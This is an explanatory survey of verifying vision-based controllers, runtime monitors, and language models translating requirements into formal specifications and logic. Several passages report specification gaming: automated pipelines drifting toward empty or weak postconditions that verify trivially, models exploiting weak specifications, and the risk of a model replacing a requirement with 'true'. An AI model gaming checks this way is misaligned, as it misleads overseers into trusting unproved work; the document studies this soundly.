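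With correct readings, the controller in this model never fails, because it steers the aircraft back to the centreline from each of the 15 combinations of position and heading. Every failure therefore comes from wrong readings, which are common. When the aircraft is exactly on course, the measured rates imply a 39% chance at each step that the controller turns instead of going straight ahead.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images in operation come from the same mix as the test images, and that this mix never changes. Their model also draws a new reading at every step without regard to the previous one, so successive errors in the model are related only through the aircraft's position.

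Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much the mix matters. They divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and made a separate table for each. TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance of failure over two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight at least 90% of the time:

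| Light during the two periods | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

The figure from the single table is ten times too high by day and little more than half the true figure by night. It is roughly right as an average. The accuracies imply that about 43% of the images were bright, and weighting the 3.0% for day and the 55.1% for night accordingly gives 33%. But the average is wrong for an aircraft taxiing in either condition, and collecting more images in the same proportions would not fix the problem.

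Designers may not know in advance how the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues use the same idea as the invariant in the highway proof. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position that still holds after any period, bright or dark, in which the aircraft has not failed. If the chance of failure in each period is at most ε, the chance over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever the order of bright and dark periods. They proved this for the taxiing aircraft with ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two periods and 97% for ten. The ten-period bound is correct but too loose to help in planning a long taxi.

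The bound also covers only bright and dark periods. Fog or snow would need its own images and table, and Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as dusk, to future work.

Even in unchanged conditions, an error table can make a system look safer than it is. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* gives two reasons. First, the error rates come from a limited number of images. TaxiNet never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, so the model treats this mistake as impossible. But if the true rate were 0.14%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no such mistakes in that many images. Second, a network's performance varies within a band. If a detector finds a lorry 95% of the time at 40 m and 75% of the time at 60 m, a single entry of 85% for the whole band is too optimistic at the far end, where the car needs to start braking.

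The method in that work replaces each rate with a range that allows for both problems. In simulated emergency braking with a widely used type of object detector, its predictions were cautious enough, while those of simpler models were not. Păsăreanu and colleagues had also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but this calculation covered no more than four steps in two hours, whereas the version without intervals covered 30 steps in a fraction of a second.

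### Errors that last for several frames

A per-image error rate does not show how the errors are spread over time. Suppose a car approaches a lorry at 20 m/s for ten seconds, taking 20 images a second, and its detector misses the lorry in 10% of the images. If the misses are scattered, each one delays the car's reaction by 0.05 seconds, in which the car travels 1 m. If all 20 misses occur in a row, the car travels 20 m without detecting the lorry.

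*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated how detection errors affect a car following another vehicle. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until the detector found the other vehicle about 75% of the time, after which better detection made no difference. Below 75%, the car could still avoid a collision if the gaps between detections were short enough. There is no reason to expect the same threshold for a different car or pattern of errors.

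Many causes of detection errors persist from one image to the next, like the bright sky behind a white lorry in the earlier example. *PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for virtual testing of cars, lists distance, blind spots, an object's size and colour, and other objects that hide it as causes. Errors in successive images are therefore least likely to be independent for the objects that are hardest to detect, and these objects matter most for safety.

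*The missing link* (2021) describes how a safety argument could deal with this. The first step is to identify the dangerous sequences of errors. For example, repeated errors in the location of an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of its speed, causing the automated car to turn left in front of it. The argument then needs a formula that gives an upper limit on the chance of such a sequence, based on the error rates for single images. The formula can differ between conditions, so somebody has to find out how errors cluster in each.

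The separate tables for bright and dark images capture some of the dependence between errors at different steps, since the model keeps the light the same for 20 steps at a time. Within each 20-step period, however, the model still draws the errors independently.

### Verifying through an artificial camera

A third group of researchers keeps the vision network and replaces the camera with a trained image generator, a network that takes a state such as "30 m from the obstacle" and produces the picture the camera would take there. The generator, the vision network and the controller together form one large network that takes in a state and returns an action, and verifiers can analyse it much as they analysed the highway network. The proof then covers the vision network's mistakes, so nobody has to measure them separately.

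In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied this to a car that has to stop before an obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell is verified if every run that starts in it is safe for every picture the generator can produce. It is falsified if at least one simulated run from it fails, so a falsified cell may also contain safe starting points.

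| Images and method | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | Graphics-processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The proof now depends on the generated pictures matching those of the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects the two, and they measured the match only on simulated images. On a scale where 1 means an identical picture, the generator behind the fully decided greyscale result scored 0.449. It reproduced the average brightness of the road scene but lost its structure. Their own generator for colour images scored 0.823, but the verification that uses it is incomplete.

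A similar trade-off affects the vision network. In ten hours of computing, the method verified 120 cells for a small network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 m on average, but only 10 cells for a larger network whose estimates were off by 0.17 m. An engineer who needs a proof therefore has a reason to choose the less accurate network.

Changing conditions are easier to include here than in an error table, if the designers thought of them. Besides the state, the generator in the colour experiment takes a few numbers that represent physical conditions such as lighting. The proof covers every combination within a stated range, whether the conditions stay the same throughout the run or change at every step. It therefore covers persistent errors caused by poor light within that range, but not rain that never appeared in the training images. The generator also cannot draw objects that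 were missing from those images.

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) simplify the generator to draw exactly one picture for each state and train it to be accurate mainly in the parts of the image that influence the controller. On three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, runs with generated pictures deviated from runs with the simulator's camera by 0.07% to 0.8% of the range of possible states. On a braking task, they deviated by 4.45%. When the researchers also varied the strength of the brakes, 55.55% of the starting conditions remained undecided after 800 seconds of computing.

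A generator that produces only one image per state cannot show the same state in different lighting, such as at noon and at dusk. Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold only for the system with the artificial camera, and that the generator may not be able to handle large changes in lighting.

Explicit geometry can remove the difference between the generated picture and the real one in very simple scenes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* treats a scene as a few cut-out shapes, such as a cart and a pole, and calculates how each pixel changes as the shapes move and rotate. The resulting bounds on every pixel are exact enough for a proof because the simulator draws its picture with the same formula. More complex scenes, such as a street in the rain, cannot be broken down into a few shapes this way.

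### Detecting unreliable inputs

Each of these proofs stops applying when its assumption fails, so engineers add detectors for suspicious inputs. When a detector raises an alarm, the vehicle slows down, stops or hands over to a person. Detectors also raise false alarms, so the vehicle sometimes does this unnecessarily.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) combines a detector for unusual images with limits on perception error. Its controller for a taxiing aircraft assumes errors of at most 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 m in position, but heavy weather can push the errors beyond those limits. The detector is a separate network trained to reproduce familiar images. If it reproduces the current image badly, the image is probably unusual, and the aircraft brakes to a stop.

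With the detector set to a risk tolerance of 5%, the aircraft almost never stopped in runs where the readings stayed within the limits. More than 80% of the stops prevented a failure, and the rest were unnecessary. The unnecessary stops are consistent with the low rate of false alarms because a reading can exceed the limits without the aircraft leaving the runway.

Păsăreanu and colleagues found a smaller benefit and a larger drawback. Their guard checks TaxiNet's internal values for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If it finds one, the system discards the image and takes another, giving up after a set number of rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the test images. Among those it accepted, the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%, and the share of correct positions from 62% to 66%.

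In their model the aircraft rarely stops, because rejections are treated as independent, which gives three in a row a probability of 0.179³, or 0.6%. But if the guard rejects an image because the taxiway is dark, it will probably reject the next one for the same reason, and the aircraft will stop far more often than the model predicts.

A detector also needs a definition of a bad input. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compares two definitions. A detector trained to recognise large reading errors raised alarms in situations the controller could handle and underestimated the danger in others. A detector trained on images that lead to the aircraft's failure learned, for example, that positions close to the runway's edge are dangerous.

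It also found that on some runways an image that leads to failure by day is harmless at night, because the lit centreline lights make it easier for TaxiNet to locate the aircraft. But Watson and colleagues found that TaxiNet did much worse in the dark on Boeing's images. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a condition that makes the network less accurate in one place will do so in another.

*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) describes an earlier version of this detector, which slows the aircraft until the images look normal again. One of the errors it has to handle is TaxiNet mistaking runway markings for the centreline. Slowing down considerably reduced the set of starting positions from which the aircraft could fail, but some remained.

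Recognising a problem helps only if the vehicle can then respond safely. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated runs that failed despite its monitor. In all 30, the backup controller had already taken over but could not prevent the failure, often because traffic was dense. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robots controlled by AI models that turn images and instructions into movements, recommends evaluating an alarm together with the action it triggers.

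According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, a backup can inherit a sensor's error just as a monitor can. For example, a car that pulls over when it detects that its camera is unreliable may still need that camera to find the hard shoulder.

### How much failure remains

The cleanest measurement comes from a second experiment by Watson and colleagues, on a simulated model racing car. A small neural network estimates the car's position and heading from laser scanner readings. Given correct estimates, the controller completes any combination of bends and straights if the car starts each section of track facing forwards, so any failure from such a start is due to the network.

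With the network's estimates, the worst-case chance of failure was zero on four straight sections, 6.9% on four right-hand bends and 33.8% on four left-hand bends. These figures allow the car to start off-centre or at an angle up to 10% of the time. Even if all of those runs failed, at least 26% of the runs with a perfect start would also have to fail to reach 33.8%. The controller makes no mistakes with correct inputs, but with the network's estimates it fails in at least a quarter of its runs around a left-handed loop.

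Watson and colleagues advise taking their high failure probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse. In the taxiing model, for instance, one wrong turn can move the aircraft a whole band sideways, more than 3 m. They expect lower figures from more accurate models. But assuming that errors are independent can make the figures too low, since it makes long runs of misreadings rare. Nobody in these studies measured how often a real vehicle fails, so the results do not show which effect is larger.

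The comparisons within each model are more reliable than the absolute figures, because the cases being compared share the same simplifications. With the same controller, the taxiing aircraft never fails when its readings are correct, but it fails in up to 3% of runs in bright light and up to 55% in the dark. A failure probability for a controller that depends on a camera therefore means little unless the light, weather and run length are also given.

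## Experiments on language models writing the specification

The taxiing experiments require the aircraft to stay within 10 m of the centreline, which is easy to write as a formula. Most requirements begin as English sentences that are less precise. Language models increasingly translate these into formal statements, often in pipelines where models also write the program and the proof.

Take a shop's rule that it refunds orders within 30 days. A model might translate it as

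if the program returns "pay", then today − purchase_date ≤ 30.

The verifier checks that the program meets this statement. It ignores the English rule, even if a programmer copies the rule into the file as a comment. If the shop meant 30 days from delivery, the program wrongly refuses a customer who asks on day 35 about a parcel that arrived on day 21. The proof is still correct, because the statement does not mention delivery.

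People make such mistakes too, as the audit of Amazon's C library showed. But weak statements are easier to prove than strong ones, so an automated pipeline that retries until the verifier accepts something will tend to end up with weak statements unless another check prevents it.

### Programs that promise nothing

In Dafny, a postcondition is a condition on a program's result that the verifier has to prove. For a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, a full postcondition requires that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger. Dafny also accepts programs without a postcondition, but then it checks little more than that the program is well formed and terminates.

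Vempaty and colleagues measured how often this happens in a pipeline by Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula. In the pipeline, a language model takes a programming task described in English and solves it in Dafny, and a compiler turns the verified program into Python. Vempaty and colleagues reran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short programming tasks, with ten attempts at each task.

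| Collection | Verifier accepts | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses a named specification | Attempts that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

The verifier accepted 99.1% of the HumanEval programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no statement about the answer to prove, so a reader who sees them called "verified" would probably think more had been proved than was. The last column shows that acceptance is weak evidence of correctness. On LiveCodeBench, the verifier accepted 92% of the attempts, while 55% passed the tests.

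The likely cause is the example in the pipeline's prompt. It shows a program without a postcondition, followed by "expect" statements that list the answers for particular inputs. Dafny assumes these statements during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. The model followed this example, so Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single verification rate rather than the pipeline. They used one family of models and did not vary the prompt, so they cannot separate the prompt's influence from the model's.

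Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval and by 6.5 and 9.4 points on the other collections. This is weak evidence that writing specifications harms the code, because only 86 HumanEval programs had a postcondition and the model may have written postconditions mostly for harder tasks.

### What a missing reference shows

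The 1.9% comes from a check that searches the program's text for at least one postcondition mentioning a condition from the separate specification file. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds and involves no proving.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. A function that doubles a number can promise directly that its result equals 2 × x. That is a complete specification, and it fails the check. A named condition that is always true passes. Three versions of the task "return the maximum" show how the checks differ:

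| Postcondition | Program | Verifier | Reference check | Does the postcondition rule out the answer 0 for 5, 3, 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, although a separate file defines the maximum correctly | Always returns 0 | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| The result meets "MaxCorrect", which requires only a number of at least 0 | Always returns 0 | Accepts | Accepts | No |
| The result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger | Returns the maximum | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |

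The true share of accepted HumanEval programs with a useful postcondition could therefore be higher than 1.9%, but no higher than 5.3%, because the rest have no postcondition.

### Verified programs that fail tests

Vempaty and colleagues built the reference check into their pipeline, VCG, after about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed it in an internal audit. VCG now rejects components that fail, and all 18,008 verified components it produced in their experiments pass.

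They then ran VCG on two collections of Rust programming tasks, where the verifier could check every part of a program. On the first collection, 1,080 programs were fully verified, and 124 of them (11.5%) failed tests that the pipeline had not seen. On the second, VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed.

If the tests and the tools are right, each failure means that the specification allowed a wrong answer, because the proof guarantees that the program's answer satisfies the specification. But a test can also fail because of an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, an error in the code that feeds in the test inputs or the expected answer, or a timeout. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so 11.5% and 14.8% are only rough indications of how often the specifications were at fault.

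Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) looked at specifications directly in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. "Vericoding" is their word for having a model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust. Language models had translated many of them from another formal language, Python tasks or software documentation.

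The team read five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had badly translated ones. With eight or nine sources per language, the sample had at most about 125 programs, so 9% is roughly 11. Weak specifications may be rarer in the whole collection, because they are easier to satisfy and the sample contained only successes.

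The 15% is notable because a language model had already checked the translations against their originals for missing requirements. Some of the faulty specifications, for arithmetic on large numbers, had been translated from Dafny to Verus. Both languages are formal, so the ambiguity of English cannot explain those errors.

Where a specification was too weak, the models often gave trivial solutions, which the benchmark counts as correct. On one set of tasks, the team also gave the models the English description, but this did not significantly raise the success rate. Noticing a gap between the English and the formula would not have improved a model's score, which depends only on the formula. The team's software prevents models from editing the specification, because a model could otherwise replace a hard requirement with "true" and prove that.

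### Testing specifications on wrong answers

Post2Exe, a check that comes with VeriContest, tests the postcondition directly, while running the program tests the specification only indirectly. Post2Exe turns the postcondition into a small program that takes an input and a proposed answer, then runs that program on right and wrong answers. A good postcondition for finding a list's maximum accepts 7 for the list 5, 3, 7 and rejects 0. Lahiri's completeness test uses the same idea.

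Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's full set of checks, including Post2Exe, to the 1,316 VCG programs that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) had specifications that passed the checks. The full set also compares each program's assumptions with the intended ones, so some of the rejected programs may have had a sound postcondition. When a specification fails the checks, the proof gives less assurance than it appears to, and the verifier may accept a later code change that introduces a bug.

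These checks discard bad specifications instead of repairing them, which wastes many attempts. Of 6,870 attempts at VeriContest tasks, 1,545 were fully verified and 535 (7.8% of all attempts) remained at the end. The best previously published rate was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, but the two results were obtained with different procedures and budgets.

The method also depends on someone knowing some wrong answers, and a shop's refund policy, unlike a programming contest, usually doesn't come with test cases. For example, testing would reveal the gap in the Cedar refund rule only if someone thought to try a refund split into two parts.

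### From an instruction to a formula about time

Engineers who want to give a robot a verified plan face the same translation problem, but it is harder because the instruction describes a sequence of events. They usually translate it into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. A temporal logic formula is true or false of a whole run, such as a robot's path, so a planner can search for a path that makes it true.

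Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". Write F₁₀ for "at some time in the next 10 seconds" and G₁₀ for "at every time in the next 10 seconds". With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the instruction has two plausible translations:

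F₁₀ B ∨ (F₁₀ C ∧ G₁₀ ¬A)

F₁₀ (B ∨ C) ∧ G₁₀ ¬A

The upper formula requires the robot to avoid A only if it goes to C, while the lower one requires it to avoid A in any case. Suppose A is an area where people are working and the shortest way to B leads through it. A planner that receives the upper formula may send the robot through A, and a proof that the path satisfies the formula would still be correct. If the person meant the lower formula, the robot has done what they tried to forbid.

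Other errors come from the translator and not from the sentence. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, found that most of their system's mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", with F and G now covering the whole future, the model wrote

F (monument ∧ photo) ∧ G monument

when the correct formula was

F (monument ∧ photo ∧ G monument).

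The wrong version requires the robot to be at the monument at every moment, including the start. A robot that starts elsewhere cannot satisfy it, so the planner finds no plan and somebody will notice the error. The wrong reading of "while avoiding A" is more dangerous because the planner does find a plan, so the error may go unnoticed.

### Correct form and correct meaning

Language models are much better at the form of temporal-logic specifications than at their meaning. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models produce well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but that no study they found brought errors of meaning below 10% across open-ended tasks.

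The gap between valid and correct specifications is widest for planning problems. In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal, and a planner works out the steps. On Planetarium, a benchmark for translating English into such files, GPT-4o without further training produced valid files in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its files described the same problem as the reference answer. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. If a file puts a block on the table when the instruction puts it on another block, the planner returns a correct plan for the wrong starting position.

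GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so the best translators today would probably do better than these rates. The results still show that a high rate of valid output is not evidence that the output has the intended meaning.

For temporal logic, part of the gap comes from how researchers measure success. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* that the accuracies above 90% in earlier work are usually for formulas with placeholders. A translator that turns "You have an apple until you eat it" into "prop1 until prop2" counts as correct. A robot also needs each placeholder matched to something in its own system, and a formula with the right structure can still send it to the wrong item. In the paper's warehouse tasks, for example, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" has to become deliver(bench,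 loading_dock).

In a follow-up, English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, scored translators both ways on this benchmark:

| Translator | Measure | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL | Shape correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lang2LTL | Shape and names correct | 73.6% | 59.0% | 38.8% |
| GinSign | Shape correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GinSign | Shape and names correct | 98.3% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

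Lang2LTL, an earlier system, matches phrases to names by their similarity. GinSign uses a small language model that can choose only from the system's own list of names. It picks the action, discards all objects of the wrong type, and then picks the object, so it cannot invent a name or produce a command such as delivering a location to an item. Much of the earlier gap thus comes from matching phrases to names, which has a workable solution when the list of names is fixed and known.

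The results may overstate how well GinSign works, however. English and colleagues tested it only on their own benchmark, which generates sentences from 43 templates and has at most 175 objects in any of its three settings. Staff in a real warehouse would refer to objects in more varied ways.

The benchmark also supplies two example runs for each formula, one that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. A translator could check its output against such runs, much as Post2Exe uses right and wrong answers. For the monument instruction, a run that starts elsewhere and ends at the monument would expose the misplaced bracket. For the ambiguous instruction, only a run that passes through A on its way to B distinguishes the two readings. A run that reaches B and stays out of A satisfies both, and a run that reaches neither B nor C violates both.

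### Asking the user

Only the person who gave an ambiguous instruction can settle what it means, so Fushimi and colleagues generate several formulas for it. Their grammar-based parser keeps all the likely ways of attaching a phrase such as "while avoiding A" to the rest of the sentence. Their system converts each reading into a formula, merges equivalent formulas and ranks those that remain. They propose showing the user the path the robot would take under each formula, which a person can judge without knowing temporal logic.

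In the case studies, the system returned several formulas for each ambiguous sentence and one for each clear sentence. It detects only ambiguity in sentence structure, and only within a small vocabulary of words such as "reach" and "avoid". It would not detect that "reach B" does not specify how close to B is close enough.

Other systems ask the user clarifying questions. Dantas and colleagues report that these questions reduce errors of meaning but do not remove them, particularly for new or ambiguous requirements. If a system relies on a language model's uncertainty to decide when to ask, it asks nothing when the model reads a sentence the same way every time, even if a person would see a second reading.

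### Translation with a statistical guarantee

The translator from Sundarsingh and colleagues lets its user choose a success rate in advance. It uses conformal prediction, the statistical method also used in the shield that keeps a set of possible states.

The translator builds a formula one symbol at a time. For each symbol, it queries GPT-4o ten times and records how often each valid answer comes back, counting synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle" as one answer. To test how reliable these frequencies are, the researchers first run the system on 200 instructions with known formulas. For each instruction, they record the lowest frequency of the correct symbol at any step, from GPT-4o or from a second model, DeepSeek v3.

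For a 95% target, the researchers set a cut-off that all the correct symbols reach in at least 191 of the 200 instructions. A new instruction of the same kind is equally likely to take any rank among the 201 instructions that include it. The probability that all its correct symbols reach the cut-off is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%.

When it translates the new instruction, the system keeps every answer that reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it also queries DeepSeek v3 and keeps only the answers that reach the cut-off with both models. If there is still more than one, the user chooses. If the user always chooses correctly, the formula is right whenever every correct symbol reached the cut-off. The user has to choose among operators and conditions, which is harder than comparing two paths on a map.

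The researchers tested this on delivery and transport tasks like those in the calibration set, and on unfamiliar tasks, such as sending sensor data once another robot has confirmed something:

| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Familiar tasks that needed the user | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
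| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks the system met its targets almost exactly. It rarely needed the user's help, in large part because of the second model. Without that model, the user had to help with 30% to 37% of the instructions. On a similar set of tasks, taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer at each step gave correct formulas 87.4% of the time, and Lang2LTL reached 82.9% with added examples. That is far above Lang2LTL's 38.8% in the warehouse benchmark, probably in part because these instructions named objects plainly, as in "crate 8".

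At a 95% success rate, a robot that receives 50 instructions a day fails to translate two or three of them correctly. Some of these failures are harmless because the system stops without a formula. In others, only a wrong symbol reaches the cut-off, so the robot acts on the wrong formula without warning anyone.

The guarantee no longer applies on unfamiliar tasks. With a 99% target, the system's error rate rose from under 1% to 15.5% on these tasks, but it consulted the user on only 6% of instructions, up from 4%. An operator who watched only the number of questions would hardly have noticed the difference. Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest a version of the method that tolerates limited changes in the kind of task, but leave it to future work.

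The guarantee also depends on who decided which formulas were correct. One instruction in Sundarsingh and colleagues' collection told the robot to stay out of region 5 until it had reached street 4 "while delivering" an item from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot may start the delivery at any time, or only after it reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues counted the first reading as correct and the second as an error. They note that the success rate can fall if a robot's user reads such sentences differently from the person who supplied the calibration answers.

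## Experiments on turning text into inputs for proved rules

A shop can state its 30-day refund rule correctly and prove that its program follows the rule, yet still refund a customer who doesn't qualify if the program receives the wrong delivery date. Ordinary code can read the date from a database, but if the date appears only in a customer's message, a language model usually has to extract it. The program then applies the rule to whatever date the model outputs.

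Several teams have measured how often this step goes wrong. Their systems apply formal rules using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. The solvers are reliable, so most errors come from the rules or from the facts the model supplies.

### Checking a chatbot's answer

Amazon Web Services has built a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a written policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain it with a park's admission rules:

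- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors may pay up to half of their admission with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells credits in fives. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that it is not.

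The tool has already turned the policy into logic. To do this, a language model goes through the document passage by passage and writes down variables, such as isLowSeason, and rules, such as "if isLowSeason, then admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee". The tool then merges variables that mean the same thing. People can inspect the rules in structured English and correct them.

When the chatbot answers, a language model translates the question and answer into premises and a conclusion that use the same variables:

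premises: ageClass = SENIOR, isLowSeason, totalAdmissionFund = 35.4

conclusion: not isEntryAllowed

The solver, Z3, then checks whether the conclusion can be false given the rules and premises. If the conclusion must be true, the answer is "valid". If it must be false, the answer is "invalid". If it could be either, the tool reports that the answer doesn't follow. If the premises contradict the rules, the tool reports that the situation is impossible.

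Here Z3 finds that both are possible. Without credits, the visitor pays 60% of $37.50, plus $10, plus tax, which comes to $35.75. With 15 credits, the discount shrinks and the admission fee rises to $38.125, but the credits cost $9 and cover $15 of the fee. The visitor then spends $9 + $23.125 = $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. The visitor can get in, and the tool doesn't approve the answer. Two Claude models from 2025 that judged the answer directly accepted it, because they assumed that giving up part of the discount could not save money.

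The calculation is right for the rules as the tool wrote them, but they apply the tax to what the visitor spends, which is only one possible reading. If the park meant 10% of the admission fee, the tax would be $3.81, the total with credits would be $35.94, and the chatbot's "no" would be correct with all the other rules unchanged. Z3 can't determine which reading the park intended.

### Comparing several translations

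To catch translation errors, the tool has three language models independently translate the question and answer, and Z3 compares the translations by meaning. The score for each pair of premises and conclusion is the share of translations that logically imply "if these premises, then this conclusion". Translations that word the same condition differently therefore count as agreeing. A translation that rules out the premises doesn't count as support, because it would vacuously support every conclusion.

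If two models translate the text to mean that entry is not allowed and the third translates it to mean that entry is allowed, the two translations score 2/3 and 1/3. By default the tool requires a score of 3/3. If no translation reaches it, the tool reports that the translation is ambiguous and shows a case in which the translations disagree.

### What "99% soundness" measures

In logic, a proof method is sound if it never proves a false statement. Bayless and colleagues use the word for a measured rate:

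soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions).

A tool that approves nothing scores 100% on this measure.

The test used questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under stated conditions. The test set has 349 correct answers, plus 173 added ones that the tool should not approve, mostly made by dropping a condition or reversing a claim. The reported counts are three times these numbers, so they presumably cover three runs.

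| Checker | Wrong answers approved, of 519 | Right answers approved, of 1,047 | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 22 | 332 | 98.6% | 6.2% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 13 | 163 | 99.2% | 7.4% |
| Three language-model judges agree | 26 | 304 | 98.3% | 7.9% |
| One language-model judge | 81 | 560 | 94.8% | 12.6% |

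With three agreeing translations, the tool passed its 99% target but approved only 15.6% of the right answers. Someone relying on an approval needs to know how often approvals are wrong, and on that measure the tool did hardly better than three judges. Requiring agreement removed 9 of the 22 wrong approvals but also half of the right ones. The "soundness" rose because the tool approved fewer answers, but each approval was slightly more likely to be wrong.

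These shares depend on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the test set, a third of its answers were wrong. If only a tenth were, the same error rates would give a soundness above 99.7%, and fewer than 2% of approvals would be wrong.

Bayless and colleagues argue that the low approval rate is acceptable because, in regulated industries, a wrong approval is far worse than a wrong rejection. A rejected answer can go to a person, or back to the chatbot for revision with Z3's counterexample. On policies from six businesses, the share of approved answers rose from 10.8% to 43.9% after three rounds of revision.

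Revising an answer until a checker accepts it can also select for answers that the checker wrongly accepts. The test set included 14 questions that the documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds of revision, Automated Reasoning checks had approved an answer to one of them, three judges in agreement had approved answers to nine, and a single judge had approved answers to all 14.

### When every translator makes the same mistake

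Comparing translations reveals only disagreements, so it misses errors that all the models make. Suppose a 65-year-old visitor asks whether they qualify for the senior discount, and the chatbot says yes. The park's discount is for people over 65, but many places count 65-year-olds as seniors. If all three models write ageClass = SENIOR, the score is 3/3 and Z3 proves that the wrong answer is valid.

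The test results suggest that such shared errors are common. With one translation, the tool approved 4.2% of the wrong answers. If three translators erred independently at that rate, all three would be wrong about the same answer less than once in 10,000 cases, and probably none of the 519 wrong answers would be approved, but 13 were. Some of the 13 may not be due to shared misreadings. All the translators use the same formal policy, so an error in the policy would affect all of them, and a few of the test labels may be wrong. Bayless and colleagues don't break the 13 down by cause.

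*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes a system for training language models to follow explicit rules. A model first converts a text into a structured list of its claims, calculations and citations. Ordinary code then applies rules to the list, such as "every factual claim cites one of the supplied documents". The best models made errors in 3.2% of these conversions, and combining several models reduced this to 1.4%. Ball doesn't state how many models were combined. If three models had each erred independently 3.2% of the time and decided by majority vote, the rate would have been about 0.3%.

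Asking the same model again helps even less. The lists extracted on repeated runs agreed 99.6% of the time, but 3.2% of them were wrong, so most errors must have recurred on every run.

An extraction error can hide a violation. If the model leaves an uncited claim off the list, the citation rule won't flag it. Across Ball's experiments, each additional percentage point of extraction error was associated with about 0.8 points more rule violations in the trained models. *CAPE* is a company's own account of its product, but the direction of this result is plausible because the rules can only be as accurate as the lists. *CAPE* also reports that the share of correct conversions rose from 72% in 2023 to 96% in 2025, so error rates for today's models are probably lower.

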